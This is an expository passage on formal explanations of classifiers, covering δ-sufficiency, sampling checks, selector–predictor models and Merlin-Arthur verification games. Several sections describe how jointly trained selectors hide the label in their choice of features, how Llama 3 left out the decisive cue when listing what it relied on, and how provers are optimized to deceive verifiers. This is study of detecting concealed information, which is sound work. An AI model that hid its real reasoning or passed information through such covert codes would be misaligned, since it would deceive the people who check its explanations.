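Deciding exactly whether a feature set's precision is at least δ is a counting problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) show that it is hard for PP, the class of questions about whether more than half of all cases have some property. PP contains coNP, so checking this weaker claim exactly is at least as hard as checking strict sufficiency. The hard cases are those in which the precision is extremely close to δ, because with 40 free features, one completion out of a trillion can then determine whether the set passes.

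Few recipients care about such cases. Subercaseaux and colleagues point out that a bank customer who asks for a 95% explanation won't mind if the true figure is 94.9997%. Once the checker may be wrong about sets close to the threshold, random sampling is enough. The checker fills in the free features at random *M* times, runs the model on each completion and records how often the output matches. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed rate is within *t* of the true precision with probability at least 1 − γ if

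*M* ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2*t*²).

For an error of 0.05 with 99% confidence, this gives about 1,060 samples, regardless of the number of features or the size of the network. To test a claim of 95% precision, the recipient could accept if at least 90% of the samples match. This test has at least a 99% chance of accepting a true claim, and at least a 99% chance of rejecting a set whose precision is below 85%. It gives no such guarantee for sets with precision between 85% and 95%.

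*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares sampling with approximate model counting, which gives a stronger guarantee because it bounds the relative error instead of the absolute error. The two methods gave similar precisions, and sampling was much faster. An absolute error of 0.05 is too coarse to check a claimed precision such as 0.999999, but the recipient can test such a claim by looking for mismatches. If about 4.6 million samples contain none, the recipient can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million.

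To run this check, the recipient needs to obtain the model's output on any chosen input, which doesn't require seeing the weights, and to draw independent completions from the agreed distribution with the features in *S* held fixed. When the other features are filled in uniformly, coin tosses are enough to draw the completions. With a source that produces only complete inputs, the recipient has to discard those that don't match *x* on *S*. If *S* fixed 20 yes/no features and all inputs were equally likely, only about one in a million would match.

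The recipient should also draw new samples after receiving the explanation, because a bank that tries many sets and reports the one with the best estimate will tend to report one whose estimate is too high by chance. To have 99% confidence that its estimates for 1,000 candidates are all within 0.05 of the true values, the bank needs about 2,440 samples per candidate.

### Why the deletion algorithm stops working

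Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, but it can lower a set's precision. In the table, {1} has a precision of 7/8 and {1,4} has a precision of 3/4, because fixing feature 4 at 0 means that feature can no longer help the applicant.

The deletion algorithm from the earlier sections tries each feature only once, so it can now return a larger set than necessary. Suppose the threshold δ is 0.8 and the algorithm takes the lender's features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. It keeps feature 1 and deletes feature 2. It then keeps feature 3, because {1,4} has a precision of only 3/4, and deletes feature 4. It returns {1,3}, although {1} alone would meet the threshold.

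A second pass would delete feature 3. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) that repeating the passes until no more features can be deleted yields a subset-minimal set for every monotone model. A model is monotone if gaining a feature never turns an acceptance into a refusal. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove the same result for all perceptrons when the features are independent.

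For other models, repeating the passes can fail too. Suppose a model has four yes/no features and uses these rules:

- It accepts everyone who has neither feature 1 nor feature 2.
- It accepts people with exactly one of those two if they also have feature 3.
- It accepts people with both if they also have feature 3 or feature 4.

For an applicant with all four features, {1,2} has a precision of 3/4, and {1} and {2} each have 5/8. If δ is 2/3, an algorithm that has reached {1,2} cannot delete either feature on its own, but the empty set is sufficient because its precision is 11/16. Checking that a set is subset-minimal may therefore require looking at all its subsets. Arenas and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can find subset-minimal sets of this kind even for decision trees, unless P = NP. All the difficulty is in the search, because a decision tree's precisions are easy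 to compute exactly.

### Finding a small set

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-sufficient set of at most *k* features exists is NP^PP-complete for any fixed δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. NP^PP contains the problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with an oracle for PP. By Toda's theorem, NP^PP contains Σ₂ᵖ, so the search with exact probabilities is at least as hard as it was for strict sufficiency.

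Allowing a margin lets sampling replace the oracle, but finding a small set remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the smallest size, where *d* is the number of features and α is any number above zero. Returning all the features achieves a factor of *d*. For 10,000 features and α = 0.1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of about 4,000 unless P = NP.

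The proof starts from a logical formula and replaces each variable with an AND of several new features, all of which are 1 in the instance. The AND is 1 if its features are fixed and almost always 0 if they are free, so choosing which groups to fix amounts to choosing which variables are true. The model outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every feature on a separate long list is 1. If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing the groups for its true variables is enough. Otherwise, the only option is to fix nearly the whole list, which can be made much longer than all the groups together. An algorithm that estimated even roughly the size of the smallest sufficient set could therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

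This too is a worst-case result, and two later papers avoid it by changing what the algorithm has to achieve.

Subercaseaux and colleagues restrict the problem to perceptrons with uniform filling. They rank the features by how much each helps the actual output, as for strict sufficiency, then use binary search with sampling to find how many are needed. Sampling errors can make the search go wrong only if a candidate's precision is very close to the threshold, so they choose the threshold at random between δ − ε and δ + ε. The running time is polynomial, but they describe it as already long for 500 features with ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure. They also prove that raising δ slightly can multiply the size of the smallest set by nearly the square root of the number of features.

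The algorithm in Blanc, Lange and Tan's *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) works for any model with yes/no features, but may fail on a small share of instances. On the rest, it returns a set whose precision is at least 1 − ε under uniform filling. The set's size is polynomial in 1/ε, in one over the permitted share of failures, and in the size of the smallest strictly sufficient set, averaged over all inputs. The hardness theorem doesn't apply because the algorithm doesn't have to succeed on every instance or match the smallest set for the instance at hand.

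The algorithm of Blanc and colleagues adds one feature at a time, choosing each by its effect on noise sensitivity, which is the probability that the output changes when each free feature has a small chance of being drawn again. Anchor instead adds whichever feature raises the precision most. Suppose a model accepts an input when features 1 and 2 are equal and ignores hundreds of others. Fixing any single feature leaves the precision at 1/2, so Anchor may add all the irrelevant features before either of the two that matter. If each free feature has a 10% chance of being drawn again, the noise sensitivity is 9.5%. Fixing feature 1 or 2 reduces it to 5%, while fixing any other feature leaves it unchanged.

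The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. Multiplying out the bounds in the proof gives a set size that grows with the sixth power of the average and the 30th power of 1/ε. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how small the sets are in practice.

### Averaging over all inputs

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues also study a global version of δ-sufficiency, which averages a set's precision over all inputs instead of measuring it for one applicant. They prove that, for any distribution, adding a feature to the set never lowers this average.

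If the model accepts a fraction *p* of the inputs that share some fixed values, two random members of this group get the same output with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is the group's average precision. Fixing another feature splits the group in two. If the two parts have different acceptance rates, the average precision over all the inputs in the group rises, because *p*² + (1 − *p*)² is a convex function of *p*. In the lender's model with uniform filling, fixing feature 4 splits all inputs into halves with acceptance rates of 5/8 and 3/8. The average precision rises from 1/2 to 17/32, although the precision for the applicant (1,1,1,0) falls to 3/8.

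One pass of the deletion algorithm is therefore enough again. The algorithm still has to compute the average, which is easy for an empirical distribution, one that consists of the records in a fixed dataset. It runs the model once on each record, then compares each record with those that share its fixed values. The whole procedure takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks.

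For a single applicant, precision is just as easy to compute from the same dataset, but it can still fall when a feature is added. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal set for one input to a neural network or tree ensemble remains intractable unless P = NP. If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm can find a global set for a fixed dataset whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, but no bounded factor is possible for one input.

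A global set can be much less precise for an individual than it is on average. In the lender's model, {1} has an average precision of 25/32, or about 78%. For the refused applicant (1,0,0,0), its precision is only 1/8, because the model refuses just one of the eight completions of {1}.

### How the missing features are filled in

Precision depends on the distribution of the free features. Suppose the lender has records of 100 applicants, of whom 50 have no features, 30 have only feature 1, and 20 are identical to (1,1,1,0). The model accepts only the last 20. The table compares three ways of filling in the free features. The second draws each feature separately, at its frequency in the records, and the third draws whole records that match the fixed features.

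| Features held fixed | Uniform | Separate frequencies | Matching records |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| {1} | 87.5% | 36% | 40% |
| {2,3} | 75% | 50% | 100% |

With δ = 0.8, only {1} passes under uniform filling, only {2,3} passes when the records are used, and neither passes under separate frequencies. Uniform filling gives {1} a high score because it treats most people with feature 1 as having at least one of the others, but only 40% of them do in the records. The records give {2,3} a perfect score because everyone in them with features 2 and 3 also has feature 1, although a new applicant with only features 2 and 3 would still be refused.

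A bank could therefore choose the explanation it prefers and then a distribution that supports it. The efficient search methods for single instances don't help determine which distribution is right, because both assume that the remaining features are filled in uniformly at random. Subercaseaux and colleagues note that their ranking argument fails once features have different frequencies.

Real records seem to suit a recipient who wants to know what happens to real people, but few of them match once some features are fixed. If the dataset contains exact incomes and no two are equal, fixing income alone leaves only the applicant's own record. The precision is then 100%, whatever role income plays in the model.

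The alternative is to estimate which values of the free features are likely, given the fixed ones. Bassan and colleagues list several methods, including resampling from similar records and training a generative model to fill the gaps. This introduces a second model, and the sampling bound doesn't cover its errors. With 1,060 samples, the recipient learns the precision to within 0.05 under the second model's distribution, but the precision under the real distribution may differ by much more. Testing the second model directly would require records of many real people who share the applicant's fixed features, and a lender with those records wouldn't need the model.

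## Selector–predictor models and how they pass information through useless features

A classifier that never sees the missing features does not need them filled in. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) builds such a classifier from two networks. The selector reads the whole text and selects which words to keep, and the predictor predicts the label from those words alone. This design is called selective rationalization, and the kept words are called the rationale.

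Nobody tells the selector which words matter. The two networks train together to minimize the sum

(prediction error) + λ₁ · (number of words kept) + λ₂ · (number of switches between kept and dropped words).

The second term favors short rationales, and the third favors phrases over scattered words. Ordinary gradient training doesn't work for all-or-nothing choices, so the method samples selections for each text and makes those with lower loss more likely.

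Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews that came with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For about 1,000 reviews, annotators had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect. When predicting the appearance rating, the model kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences about appearance. A comparison model that used attention to weight words reached 80.6%.

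The predictor can't have used a word it never received, so this design seems to guarantee a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects how the model reached its output. A recipient can also check the explanation by running the predictor once on the kept words, without a solver or sampling. But this check doesn't cover the selector, which processes the entire input.

### How the choice of a feature carries the label

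Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that the two networks can learn a code for the label. For example, the selector could keep only the first word of a text when the label is 0 and only the last word when it is 1. The predictor then gets every label right from the word's position, whatever the word is.

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, illustrate the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Sea is equally common in both classes, and so is sky. Suppose every picture contains both and the classes are the same size. The selector recognizes the object, then sends a patch of sea for a boat and a patch of sky for an island. The predictor learns to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky, and is always right.

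The explanation for a boat picture is then "sea", which is useless because half of all pictures with sea show islands. The precision of this feature with respect to the true label is therefore 1/2, no better than a guess. The predictor's perfect accuracy comes from the selector's *choice* of sea, so high accuracy doesn't show that the selected features are informative.

The sea is also not a sufficient set for the model as a whole. If we keep the sea and replace the boat with an island, the selector sends the sky instead and the output changes. A lender could use the same kind of code to hide its reliance on a forbidden attribute.

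### Evidence that trained models use such codes

Yu and colleagues found signs of a code when they trained Lei and colleagues' model to use reviews to classify the appearance of beers as good or bad. The model often kept only color words, such as "yellow". Most of the reviews mention color, so the networks could use some colors to signal a good rating and others to signal a bad one. The code didn't generalize well. Accuracy on new reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read everything.

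A stronger selector can make the problem worse. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. With 10% of the words kept, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% a classifier achieved with the full text. But the share of kept words from the relevant sentences fell from 86.1% to 68.4%.

In a more extreme example from *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, a published selector–predictor method, to classify handwritten digits from a single selected pixel. It was right 96.0% of the time, though the selected pixels were often black background. The choice of pixel can itself identify the digit, because a choice among 784 pixels can carry about 9.6 bits of information and naming one of ten digits takes only about 3.3.

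They also prove that joint training rewards this behavior. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes larger selections. Then the optimal selector never selects more than one feature. It classifies the input itself and passes the class to the predictor through the position of the selected feature.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train an independent evaluator on random selections, which keep or drop each pixel by a coin toss. The choice of pixels then carries no information about the digit, so the evaluator can learn only from their values. The table shows how accurately each method's own predictor and the evaluator classified digits from the same selected pixels. INVASE is another published method, BASE-X is a jointly trained comparison model, and REAL-X is the fix Jethani and colleagues propose.

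| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The L2X figure is close to the 10% expected from guessing. It may be somewhat too low, because the evaluator was trained on about 392 pixels at a time and almost never on just one. The gaps for the other methods are harder to judge, because nobody knows how well a perfect evaluator would have done.

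The same happened with chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% when measured by the evaluator, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' explanations for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29.

### A formal definition of encoding

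Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem in terms of probabilities. Let *e*(*x*) be the set of features that the selector chooses for the input *x*, and let *y* be the label. An explanation consists of a set *S* and the values *a* of its features. The selector's explanations are encoding if, with probability above zero, it produces a pair (*S*, *a*) for which

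Pr(*y*, given that *x* has values *a* on *S* and *e*(*x*) = *S*) ≠ Pr(*y*, given that *x* has values *a* on *S*).

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given the values of the selected features. The left-hand side also conditions on the selector having chosen those features. For the sea patch, the probability of a boat is 1/2 on the right and 1 on the left, so the explanation is encoding. A selector that always chooses the same set cannot encode anything, because its choice is known in advance.

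The definition also covers a less obvious case, in which the selected features are relevant but the selector omits the feature that determined its choice. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin is abnormal, the heart is probably injured and a heart scan is informative. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pass on the more useful image and leave out the blood test, even though the test affects every prediction.

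Puli and colleagues analyze a simple model with this structure. In medical terms, the blood test, the heart scan and the X-ray are each independently normal or abnormal with equal probability. The blood test determines which image is relevant, and the relevant image predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that the heart scan is abnormal can predict a bad outcome with 70% confidence, because the scan is relevant for half of the patients and no better than a guess for the rest. Someone who also knows that the selector chose the scan can be 90% confident. The explanation is encoding because knowing the selector's choice changes the probability of the outcome.

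Language models can produce encoding explanations without being trained to select features. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review applied one adjective to the writer's day and another to the film, and some then added that the reader should swap the two. For more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective did so.

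### Training the predictor separately

REAL-X trains its predictor the same way as the independent evaluator, on random selections, so the predictor never learns a code. In tests with artificial data, one feature determined which of the others affected the label. REAL-X always included that feature, while the jointly trained methods included it 24% to 62% of the time.

REAL-X can still hide such a feature when its explanations must be very short. Puli and colleagues used images in which a colored patch determined which of two animal pictures the label came from, and they limited REAL-X to selecting one patch. For every image in the dataset, it selected the relevant animal and left out the color.

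In the medical example, a predictor trained on random selections treats either image alone as 70% reliable. If the selector can send only one feature, its best choice is the relevant image. The predictor is then right 90% of the time, although its confidence is still 70%. Always sending the heart scan would avoid encoding, but the predictor would be right only 70% of the time. If the selector could send two features, sending the blood test and the relevant image would give 90% accuracy and 90% confidence. Limiting the explanation's length, which makes it easier to read, therefore rewards the selector for leaving out the blood test.

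### Predicting from what the selector leaves out

Yu and colleagues instead add a second predictor, which predicts the label from the words that the selector dropped. Training now rewards the selector when the first predictor is right and penalizes it when the second is right. In the boats example, the selector drops the boat itself, so the second predictor gets the label right and the selector is penalized.

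They require a good rationale to meet three conditions:

- The kept words predict the label as well as the whole text does.
- The dropped words leave more uncertainty about the label than the kept words do, by at least a chosen margin.
- The kept words are few and form few separate pieces.

They prove that, if the predictors are powerful enough, any selector that meets all three conditions is an optimum of the training objective.

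Adding the second predictor largely corrected the selector that had received the predicted label. The share of kept words from relevant sentences recovered from 68.4% to 85.7%, while accuracy fell only from 87.1% to 86.2%. On a dataset of shorter reviews, a predictor had reached 85.8% accuracy from the dropped words, nearly as high as the 87.0% from the kept words. Including the second predictor in training lowered these accuracies to 73.6% and 85.3%.

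However, a selector can meet all three conditions and still encode. In the medical example, it drops the blood test and the irrelevant image, which together reveal nothing about the outcome. The second predictor therefore does no better than guessing, and the encoding goes undetected. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR and FRESH, which evaluate explanations by what can be predicted from the dropped features, give this selector the best possible score.

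### Adding an adversarial selector

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adds a second selector, trained to mislead the predictor. When the model is learning what counts as evidence for a positive review, a helpful selector chooses words from positive reviews and an adversarial one chooses words from negative reviews. The predictor is trained to identify which selector chose the words.

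An adversary can exploit any code that uses features found in both classes. In Wäldchen and colleagues' example of boats and islands, the adversary sends the sky from a boat picture, and the predictor answers "island". To avoid such mistakes, the predictor stops drawing conclusions from sea or sky. The helpful selector then has to send something that the adversary can't find in the other class, such as part of the boat.

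Chang and colleagues prove a version of this argument for text. They show that the adversary's best strategy is to send each word as often as the helpful selector does, up to the word's frequency in the adversary's own reviews. For example, if every review contains a period, the adversary can copy a helpful selector that uses periods to signal positive reviews every time. But if "delicious" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the adversary can copy that signal in only 5% of negative reviews. The helpful selector therefore does best by choosing words that are more common in its own class and, among those, the ones most informative about the class.

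The proof assumes that, within each class, words occur independently and the selectors choose each word independently. Real text violates the first assumption, because "good" means something different after "not". Wäldchen and colleagues also point out that, if features were independent, one could simply model the data distribution instead of using the game.

In experiments without these restrictions, the method matched human annotations better than the model of Lei and colleagues for five of six aspects of beer and hotel reviews. For the appearance of beers, 76.2% of the words it selected were in the annotated passages, compared with 72.0% for Lei and colleagues' model. For aroma, it scored only 50.3%, compared with 70.5%. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because passages about aroma often mix praise and criticism, while their method selects evidence on one side.

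### Games with perfect equilibria

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, use a single prover that always argues for "yes" and reward the verifier for answering correctly. The prover is therefore helpful when the correct answer is "yes" and adversarial when it is "no".

The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any informative message to reject false claims. If the verifier already knows the particular case when it chooses its strategy, it can give the right answer and ignore the prover.

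The game works when the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the case, because it must then prepare for a prover that will exploit any weakness. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the protocols with perfect completeness and soundness. If both players commit at the same time, these protocols are still equilibria, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

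In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a plus sign of a certain color, but could see only part of the image. The prover learned to send the plus sign's location. The researchers then froze the verifier and optimized the prover's messages to deceive it. The verifier still rejected nearly all false claims, while one trained with a purely cooperative prover, as in the design of Lei and colleagues, rejected none.

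Researchers now also use such games to train language models to give answers that weaker models can check, as in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a separate model to rewrite a solver's answers to school math problems in checkable form. This preserved the solver's accuracy (56.9% against 57.0%), whereas the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the answers easier to check.

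The theorem of Anil and colleagues assumes that a perfect protocol exists. Wäldchen and colleagues object that many classification problems have none when the evidence must be small. For example, a small piece of a handwritten 4 may look just like part of a 9. Even where a perfect protocol exists, training may only come close to it, and the theorem doesn't establish how informative the selected features are when the verifier sometimes errs. Wäldchen and colleagues provide a bound for this case, based on measured error rates.

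## The Merlin-Arthur classifier and its bound on feature precision

The Merlin-Arthur classifier of Wäldchen and colleagues is a game with three players. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a selected part of the input. Merlin selects a part to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana selects one to lead him to the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of them made the selection and may answer "don't know". The names Merlin and Arthur come from complexity theory, where Merlin is a prover and Arthur is a verifier.

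In this section, a feature means everything Merlin or Morgana sends for one input, such as a patch of an image. It includes the selected values and their positions.

Two error rates, both measured on test data, show how well the players do:

- The completeness error ε_c is the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to name the right class when Merlin selects the feature.
- The soundness error ε_s is the share for which Arthur names the wrong class when Morgana selects it.

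Wäldchen and colleagues calculate each rate separately for the two classes and use the worse result. An answer of "don't know" counts against completeness but not against soundness. An Arthur that always answered "don't know" would have a soundness error of 0 but a completeness error of 1, so neither rate means much without the other.

Arthur's training minimizes a weighted sum,

(1 − γ)·*L*(Merlin) + γ·*L*(Morgana).

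The first term is small when Arthur gives the right class a high probability after seeing Merlin's feature. The second is small when he gives the right class and "don't know" a high combined probability after seeing Morgana's. A larger γ makes Arthur more cautious. Merlin tries to lower the first term and Morgana tries to raise the second. This training isn't guaranteed to succeed, but neither is the training of ordinary neural networks, whose accuracy is measured afterwards. Wäldchen and colleagues likewise measure the two error rates after training.

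Morgana can expose a code that a predictor trained on the dropped features misses. In the medical example from the previous section, a blood test determines which of two images is relevant, and the selector sends the relevant image without the blood test. Suppose Arthur takes any abnormal image as a sign of a bad outcome. Among patients with a good outcome, the relevant image is abnormal in 10% of cases and the other image in 50%, so at least one is abnormal in 55%, and Morgana can mislead Arthur about all of those patients. The soundness error of 0.55 reveals the problem, even though Arthur is right 90% of the time with the selector's help.

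### From sufficiency to informativeness

The recipient of Merlin's feature doesn't have to solve a coNP-complete problem to check that it is sufficient for Arthur's decision. Arthur sees only the feature, so it is sufficient by construction. However, a sufficient feature can still be useless, as the boats and islands example showed, so we need to prove that the feature itself is informative about the true label.

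Wäldchen and colleagues measure this by precision with respect to the true label. Suppose Merlin selects the feature *z* from an input *y*. Its precision is

Pr(*x* has the same label as *y*, given that *x* contains *z*),

where *x* is a random input. The average precision of Merlin is the average of this number over all inputs *y*. The definition ignores the fact that Merlin chose *z*, so a code based on Merlin's choices cannot raise it.

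Precision also determines how much information a feature carries. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If one of two outcomes has probability *p*, the entropy is

*H*_b(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when *p* is 1/2 and 0 when the outcome is certain. Wäldchen and colleagues show that learning that an input contains Merlin's feature reduces the uncertainty about its label, on average, by at least

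*H*(label) − *H*_b(average precision).

With two equally common classes, the label has an entropy of 1 bit, so an average precision of 0.8 guarantees 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The paper calls this quantity mutual information. The usual definition also averages over inputs that lack the feature, which would make the value tiny for any rare feature.

It would be simpler to measure precision directly, by counting the labels of the test inputs that contain a feature, but this works only for small features of simple data. A patch large enough to show a boat will probably never appear twice in the same dataset, pixel for pixel. As with the probabilistic explanations discussed earlier, one could train a generative model to fill in the rest of the image, but that model can hide the fault that the test should reveal. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes ships only by the water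 around them. If the ship is the selected feature, a generative model trained on the same photographs will fill in water around it, because the ships in those photographs are on water. The classifier then outputs "ship", which wrongly suggests that the ship alone was enough. The Merlin-Arthur game avoids this problem because it needs only real inputs and error rates.

### Why a feature from both classes helps Morgana

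Wäldchen and colleagues first prove a min-max theorem about ideal players. Arthur fails on an input if Merlin's feature doesn't lead him to the right answer or if Morgana's leads him to a wrong one. For any fixed strategy of Merlin's, let ε_M be the lowest failure rate that any Arthur can achieve against the best possible Morgana. Then one can remove a share of at most ε_M of the data so that every feature Merlin selects has a precision of 1 on the rest.

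To prove it, take the best Arthur and remove every input on which it fails. Suppose two of the remaining inputs, *y* and *x*, have different labels, and *x* contains the feature Merlin selects from *y*. Merlin succeeds on *y*, so Arthur responds to this feature by naming the class of *y*. But Morgana could send the same feature from *x*, and Arthur would give the same answer, which is wrong for *x*. Then *x* would already have been removed, which is a contradiction, so no such pair exists.

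The proof works only because Arthur judges each feature alone. Wäldchen and colleagues show what can go wrong in a debate, where Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's features together. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers. One class contains (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and so on, and the other contains (3,2), (5,4), (7,6) and so on. Apart from the ends of the lists, each number appears once in each class, so one number alone doesn't indicate the class. Merlin always reveals the smaller number, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest sum that fits everything revealed. For (3,4), Merlin reveals the 3. This fits (3,4) and (3,2), and Arthur picks (3,4). If Morgana also reveals the 4, only (3,4) fits. Morgana can never mislead Arthur, and he is always right, yet almost every feature has a precision of 1/2.

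### The fish and fruit dataset

The min-max theorem applies only to the data that remain after the removal. Merlin's average precision on *all* the data can be below 1 − ε_M, as Wäldchen and colleagues show with a dataset of 14 images in which each feature is a single fish or piece of fruit.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Images with one object | six, each with a different fish | six, each with a different fruit |
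| Images with many objects | one with all six fruits | one with all six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever the image contains one. Arthur answers "A" for any fish and "B" for any fruit. This works for the 12 images with one object but fails for the two crowded images, because the class A image contains only fruit and the class B image contains only fish. Morgana can mislead Arthur only on those two images, so the completeness and soundness errors are both 1/7.

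Merlin's features are uninformative despite these low error rates. Each fish and each fruit appears in exactly two images, one from each class, so its precision is 1/2. A fish becomes informative only if we remove the two crowded images, as in the theorem.

Morgana does badly here because all the features that could mislead Arthur about class B are in one image. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures this kind of bunching. Take a set *F* of features, and for each feature *z* in *F* compute the ratio

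Pr(a class B input contains *z*, given that it contains something in *F*) / Pr(a class A input contains *z*, given that it contains something in *F*).

If *F* is the set of all six fish, the numerator is 1, because the only class B image with any fish has all of them. The denominator is 1/6, because each of the six class A images with fish has a different one. The ratio is therefore 6. For a given *F*, each class A input that contains a feature in *F* is assigned the highest ratio among those features, and these ratios are averaged over all such inputs. κ is the largest average that any choice of *F* can give, with the classes in either order. For the fish and fruit dataset, κ = 6.

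### Allowing for a weaker Morgana

The soundness error would also be misleading if Morgana were bad at searching. Morgana can try every possible feature for some tables of data. For example, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven columns from 14. For images, Morgana has to be a heuristic, such as a neural network or an optimization method, and may overlook features that would mislead Arthur.

Wäldchen and colleagues therefore compare Morgana with Merlin, who also has to search. Merlin uses certain features to convince Arthur that an input belongs to class A. Some class B inputs also contain one of these features, and Morgana convinces Arthur that a share of them belong to class A. Merlin convinces him on a share of the class A inputs that contain one. The relative success rate α is Morgana's share divided by Merlin's, for whichever class gives the lower result. If Morgana's share is 40%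 and Merlin's is 80% for that class, then α = 0.5. Morgana doesn't have to find features that Merlin never uses.

### The main bound

Let *B* be the class imbalance, which is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(α*B*)).

The argument is simplest when the classes are balanced and Morgana is perfect, so that *B* = α = 1. Completeness means that at least 1 − ε_c of the inputs in class A contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of class A. At most ε_s of the inputs in class B contain such a feature, since Morgana could otherwise mislead Arthur more often than soundness allows. As a group, these features are therefore at most ε_s/(1 − ε_c) times as common in class B as in class A.

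This ratio is for the whole group, while precision depends on single features. By the definition of κ, the average ratio for a single feature is at most κ times as large. If a feature is *r* times as common in the wrong class as in the right one, the chance that a random input containing it belongs to the wrong class is *r*/(1 + *r*). Substituting κε_s/(1 − ε_c) for *r* gives the fraction in the bound. The bound also subtracts ε_c to allow for inputs on which Merlin fails, whose features might have zero precision. If Morgana is imperfect, the soundness error may underestimate how common misleading features are by a factor of up to 1/α, so the bound uses ε_s/α.

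For the fish and fruit dataset, the ratio for the whole group is 1/6, and multiplying it by κ gives 1. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36, while the true average precision is 0.5. With *n* kinds of fish and fruit instead of six, the gap between the bound and the true precision is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

The table shows what the bound guarantees for two equally common classes.

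| Both errors | κ | α | Average precision at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.14 bits |
| 0.1 | 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 bits |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.64 bits |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.49 | 0 bits |

The medical example shows that the bound in the first row can be close to the true average precision. Suppose Merlin may send two features and chooses the blood test and the relevant image. Arthur answers "don't know" unless he receives both the blood test and the image that the test points to. The image is misleading for 10% of patients, so both errors are 0.1. For these features κ and α are both 1, and the bound is 0.80. The true average precision is 0.82, because the precision is 0.9 for the 90% of patients whose image is right and 0.1 for the others.

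The bound depends on κ and α only through κε_s/α, so a κ of 6 weakens the guarantee as much as a sixfold increase in the soundness error would. The guarantee is useful only if the soundness error is well below α/κ, which a recipient cannot check without knowing κ and α.

The error rates are also estimates. With 1,000 test inputs from each class, the true rates exceed the measured ones by at most about 0.055, with 99% confidence. If the measured rates are 0.1, the true rates might therefore be 0.155, which would lower the first row's guarantee from 0.80 to 0.69. Any difference between the test data and the real world adds more error. Wäldchen and colleagues mention a well-known image dataset in which water is a strong predictor of boats. Merlin could honestly send water as evidence of a boat, because it is informative in that dataset. They prove that, apart from a small share of inputs, Merlin's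 features are either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the dataset. Seeing the water could therefore alert the recipient to a biased dataset.

### How much the guarantee depends on κ

Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ is modest and that α is not small. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, acknowledge that neither number can in general be estimated from data. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, apply the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their version of the formula omits κ, α and *B*, which amounts to setting all three to 1. With errors of 10%, they get the same 0.28 bits as in the first row of the table, but with κ = 6 the full formula would guarantee nothing at that error rate.

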